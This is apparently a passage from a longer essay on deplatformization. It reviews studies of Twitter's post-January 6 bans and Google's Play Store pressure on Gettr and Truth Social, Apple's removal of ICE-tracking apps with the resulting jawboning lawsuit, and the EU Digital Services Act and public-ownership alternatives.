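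In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) found a different pattern among people who stayed on Twitter after it suspended Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. They estimated the politics of 762 users from the news sites those users linked to, and matched them with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news in 2020. Immediately after the bans, the news the Twitter users shared became more extreme, by roughly the distance between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost. It returned to its earlier level within a few weeks and then kept becoming more moderate. The Reddit accounts showed no such long-term change.

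Buntain and Snegovaya warn against treating this as explicitly causal. They also had to exclude accounts no longer active in April 2022, which belonged disproportionately to conservatives, so they have little evidence about people who left Twitter over the bans. Few of the users they followed showed interest in moving to alt-tech. Only 16 accounts linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler before the bans and 23 did so afterwards, although people can visit a site without linking to it. Parler's users moved in greater numbers partly because their network had gone offline, while the people in the Twitter study could still use theirs.

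## App stores as rule-makers, and who oversees them

An app store can change what people post on a social network without removing the network's app. In July 2022 Google tightened the content rules of its Play Store, the official app store for Android phones. In *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, McRae (2025) presents evidence that the alt-tech networks Gettr and Truth Social responded by removing violent threats and some misinformation.

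Gettr and Truth Social both needed Google's app store to reach Android users easily, and about 42 percent of American smartphones run Android. Gettr, which a former Trump spokesman launched in July 2021, was already in the store. Without its listing, new Android users would have had to install the app by hand, and existing users would have stopped getting automatic updates. Truth Social was waiting for approval. Google rejected its app on 19 August 2022, reportedly sending screenshots of posts that incited violence, and approved it on 12 October on condition that the network removed such posts. Gab had been outside the store since 2017 and was no longer trying to get back in, so Google had little influence over it.

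Google's condition also affected people who had never used the Play Store. The posts McRae collected from the networks' public websites changed too. He argues that moderating Android users by one set of rules and everyone else by another is difficult and expensive. But Parler filtered its iPhone app separately, so a platform can limit the reach of a store's rules if it is willing to do the work.

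### What changed on Gettr and Truth Social

The study covers more than 28 million posts by 62,000 users of Gettr, Truth Social and Gab, written between February 2021 and December 2024. McRae used Perspective, a Google tool, to score each post from 0 to 1 for how threatening it was. "He needs a bullet in his head" scored 0.73. Most posts are harmless, so averages were low, with Gettr's at 0.034 before the policy.

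His method, triple differences, adds one comparison to the method that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used for Parler. He measured how much more the posts of threatening users changed than those of other users on the same network, and then subtracted the same figure for Gab:

effect = (change among threatening users − change among other users) on Gettr or Truth Social − (the same difference on Gab)

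Subtracting Gab's figure matters because people who post unusually violent things in one period tend to post milder things in the next, even without moderation. The subtraction removes this effect if it is equally strong on Gab.

The calculation places users on a continuous scale by how threatening their earlier posts were, and gives the effect per standard deviation, a unit based on how widely users differ. McRae reports in his introduction that threatening content fell by 40 to 60 percent of its earlier average for each standard deviation. His detailed estimates relative to Gab are lower, at 44 percent for Gettr and 26 percent for Truth Social. The Gettr drop is only about 0.015 on the scale from 0 to 1. But the average includes many harmless posts, so losing a fairly small number of violent ones could produce a drop of that size.

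The drop began within a week of Google's announcement and lasted until the end of 2024. Gettr users in Brazil showed a nearly identical drop, so American events, such as the FBI's search of Trump's home that August, are unlikely to have caused it.

Political posts also declined. People who had often written about election fraud, the Capitol attack or the supposed dangers of vaccines did so less after July 2022. McRae found these posts by searching for typical phrases, so his results can include posts that dispute the claims. He calls the suppressed narratives "neither illegal nor factually false". They were largely lawful in the United States, but the claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election is false. The result is still uncomfortable, because a private company's conditions seem to have reduced political speech that American law protects.

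It is less clear that the July revision itself caused all this. Google's rules already prohibited incitement to violence. The new clause dealt with apps that exploit or are insensitive to events of "significant social, cultural, or political impact" but did not mention elections. It slightly narrowed the ban on denying tragic events to cover only "well-documented" ones. In April, Google had announced broader duties to moderate users' posts, but these took effect only in October. The networks may have been responding to Google's tightening over the whole year, or to private messages from the company. Either would still show an app store's influence, but not the effect of this clause.

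McRae had no access to the networks' moderation records and could see only posts that were still online, so he cannot tell directly whether moderators deleted threats or users stopped writing them. His data also leave out accounts that the networks had closed by the time he collected it. He has indirect evidence of enforcement. After the policy, the most threatening users who left Gettr were 13 to 15 percentage points more likely than the least threatening ones to have mentioned moderation in their last month.

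People who left Gettr briefly posted more threats on Gab just before leaving, but not afterwards. Parler's shutdown, by contrast, sent users to other fringe networks. McRae suggests that a quiet change in the rules gave people no single event to react to. That is plausible, but he could not follow users to Telegram or anywhere else outside the three networks.

### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock and other apps that shared information about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), after the Justice Department demanded that it remove ICEBlock. The app let iPhone users anonymously report where they had seen ICE agents. Users could see reports from within five miles, and each report disappeared after four hours, according to Gadget Hacks.

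Apple approved ICEBlock in April 2025. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote in a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi that Apple removed the app on 2 October, within hours of hearing from the Justice Department. Bondi had told Fox News that her department contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app".

Apple gave safety as its reason, citing information from law enforcement. In September a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) stated that he had used ICEBlock to track agents before the shooting, and its members pressed Apple and Google about similar apps. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, disputed the link, arguing that reports covering a five-mile radius are little help in targeting a particular building. His argument somewhat weakens the committee's claim about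 Dallas, but it does not show that an app for locating agents is harmless.

Apple had made similar decisions before. In *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, Tsai (2025) points out that Apple does not allow apps for reporting drink-driving checkpoints, and that in 2019 it removed HKmap Live, a map that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. People could still open HKmap Live's website on their phones. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so its removal from the App Store cut it off from new users and updates.

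The safety explanation is much weaker for Eyes Up, which Apple removed the next day. Mark Hodges, who lives in Indiana, made it to archive videos of ICE operations. He says that it gives no live locations and that submissions are checked before publication. Apple had reviewed and approved Eyes Up in August, knowing what it was for, but it now told Hodges's company that, according to information from law enforcement, the app broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple rejected his appeal. Eyes Up is still available on its website and in Google's store, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

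In February 2026, Hodges's company and Kassandra Rosado sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security. Meta had removed Rosado's Facebook group about ICE sightings in Chicago after Justice Department "outreach". The plaintiffs did not sue Apple or Meta. They claimed that officials had violated the First Amendment by coercing private companies into suppressing speech, a practice lawyers call jawboning.

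In April Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs would probably win and granted a preliminary injunction. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, sets out the judge's reasons. Apple and Facebook had both found the material acceptable but changed their minds straight after officials contacted them, and those officials then publicly took credit. Bondi and Noem had made demands rather than requests and had talked of prosecutions, which Alonso called "thinly veiled threats". According to techyes' *Trump administration violated first amendment ice tracking*, he relied on a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision about a New York official who pressed companies to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association.

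The government settled in November 2026. The injunction became permanent, and the government had to tell Apple and Meta about the ruling and stop pressing companies to suppress such speech. A separate lawsuit over ICEBlock, which its makers filed in December 2025, was still pending then. Apple also faces questions from Congress. It defended the removals in a letter to Raskin in July 2026, and he responded in September by asking for an independent review of the decision, according to Alvarado (2026) in *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*.

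None of this is deplatformization as the 2021 article uses the term. ICEBlock and Eyes Up were single apps, and nobody has shown that hosts, registrars and payment firms dropped them one after another, as they did Gab. The pressure also came from a state, whereas the article is mainly about companies governing in a state's absence. The cases are still connected to deplatformization because Apple controls what most iPhone users can install. This meant the Justice Department could keep ICEBlock from new users by persuading one company, without going to court or needing a new law.

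### Who should oversee these decisions

American law leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Their contracts let them set conditions and decide whether a customer has met them, and Parler could do little about that in court. One advantage of this discretion is that a supplier can act quickly when it believes lives are at risk, as Cloudflare did with Kiwi Farms. Another is that different suppliers can reach different conclusions, as Apple and Google did over Eyes Up. But the company also judges its own decision, and Hodges could appeal only to Apple. Discretion also offers little protection against governments if companies won't use it to resist them, and Goldman thinks Apple and Facebook showed "zero backbone".

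The First Amendment addresses part of this problem by restraining officials. But Goldman points out that a court that finds unlawful pressure still cannot order Apple to restore an app, because Apple has a right to choose what it carries. The government therefore kept Eyes Up out of Apple's store for months even though it lost the argument. Goldman also asks what would have happened if Bondi and Noem had simply thanked the companies for their help. Less boastful officials might have left too little evidence for a lawsuit. The First Amendment also does not protect a platform that a company drops on its own initiative, as Amazon dropped Parler.

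The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, regulates the companies' own decisions. It sets basic duties for all online intermediaries, adds duties for hosts, and adds further duties for "online platforms", which store users' material and spread it to the public. App stores are online platforms under the Act, but a cloud host that only supplies the storage and computing behind someone else's site or app generally is not.

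| Duty under the Digital Services Act | App stores | Cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce terms of service objectively and proportionately | Yes | Yes |
| Give the customer reasons for a restriction | Yes | Yes |
| Provide a free internal complaints process | Yes | No |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement | Yes | No |

The reasons must include the facts and the rule behind the decision. An app developer then has at least six months to complain, and the store may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the developer can go to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but that body's decisions are not binding. The Act exempts small firms from the complaints and dispute duties. Apple's and Google's stores have further obligations because of their size, including independent audits and yearly assessments of the risks they pose to matters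 such as freedom of expression.

If European law had governed the American cases, Hodges could have taken his complaint to someone other than Apple. Amazon would have had to explain its decision to Parler, which it did anyway, but not to offer a complaints process or outside review. A registrar such as GoDaddy would not have had to give Gab reasons under the Act, because registering a domain does not involve storing the site's content. The Act therefore gives customers the least protection from the suppliers that can take a whole platform offline. They can still sue, but a lawsuit may take far longer than a platform can survive offline.

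Other critics are more concerned with what the Act expects companies to moderate. Monaci and Persico (2026), in *Ideological Entrepreneurs and Disinformation*, find the Act vague because its articles on large platforms' risks never mention disinformation by name. In a review for the Social Science Research Council, Van Schenck warns that far-right politicians could turn the Act against their opponents, and cites a Human Rights Watch report that people have already used the Act to censor Palestinian speech on Facebook.

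Van Dijck wants public institutions to do more to regulate platforms and build alternatives. ICEBlock is an awkward case for her because the pressure came from a public institution. She could fairly reply that Bondi bypassed the legal process, and that a proper public procedure would have required the Justice Department to prove its claims about safety. But giving public institutions more power over platforms also gives more power to whoever runs those institutions next, including people who ignore procedure. Building public services avoids some of that risk, though a public social network would still need Apple's and Google's approval to be in their app stores.

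Van Schenck goes further and proposes changing who owns the infrastructure, adopting a "digital tech deal" that the scholar Michael Kwet outlined in 2022. Governments would bring cloud servers and similar infrastructure into social ownership, subsidise open-source platforms that can exchange data with one another, and gradually replace private investment with public money. Workers and local communities would have much more say. In one of Van Schenck's examples, GoDaddy's unionised employees, not its chief executive, refuse to work with Gab.

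Van Schenck acknowledges that this would not "kick the bad guys off the internet". A bigger problem is that a vote by GoDaddy's employees would have taken away Gab's registrar as suddenly as a decision by the chief executive, and with no more of a hearing. Public ownership would need its own rules for giving reasons and hearing appeals. In the United States, a government-owned host would also have to obey the First Amendment, which protects most hate speech, so it might have to keep serving Gab.
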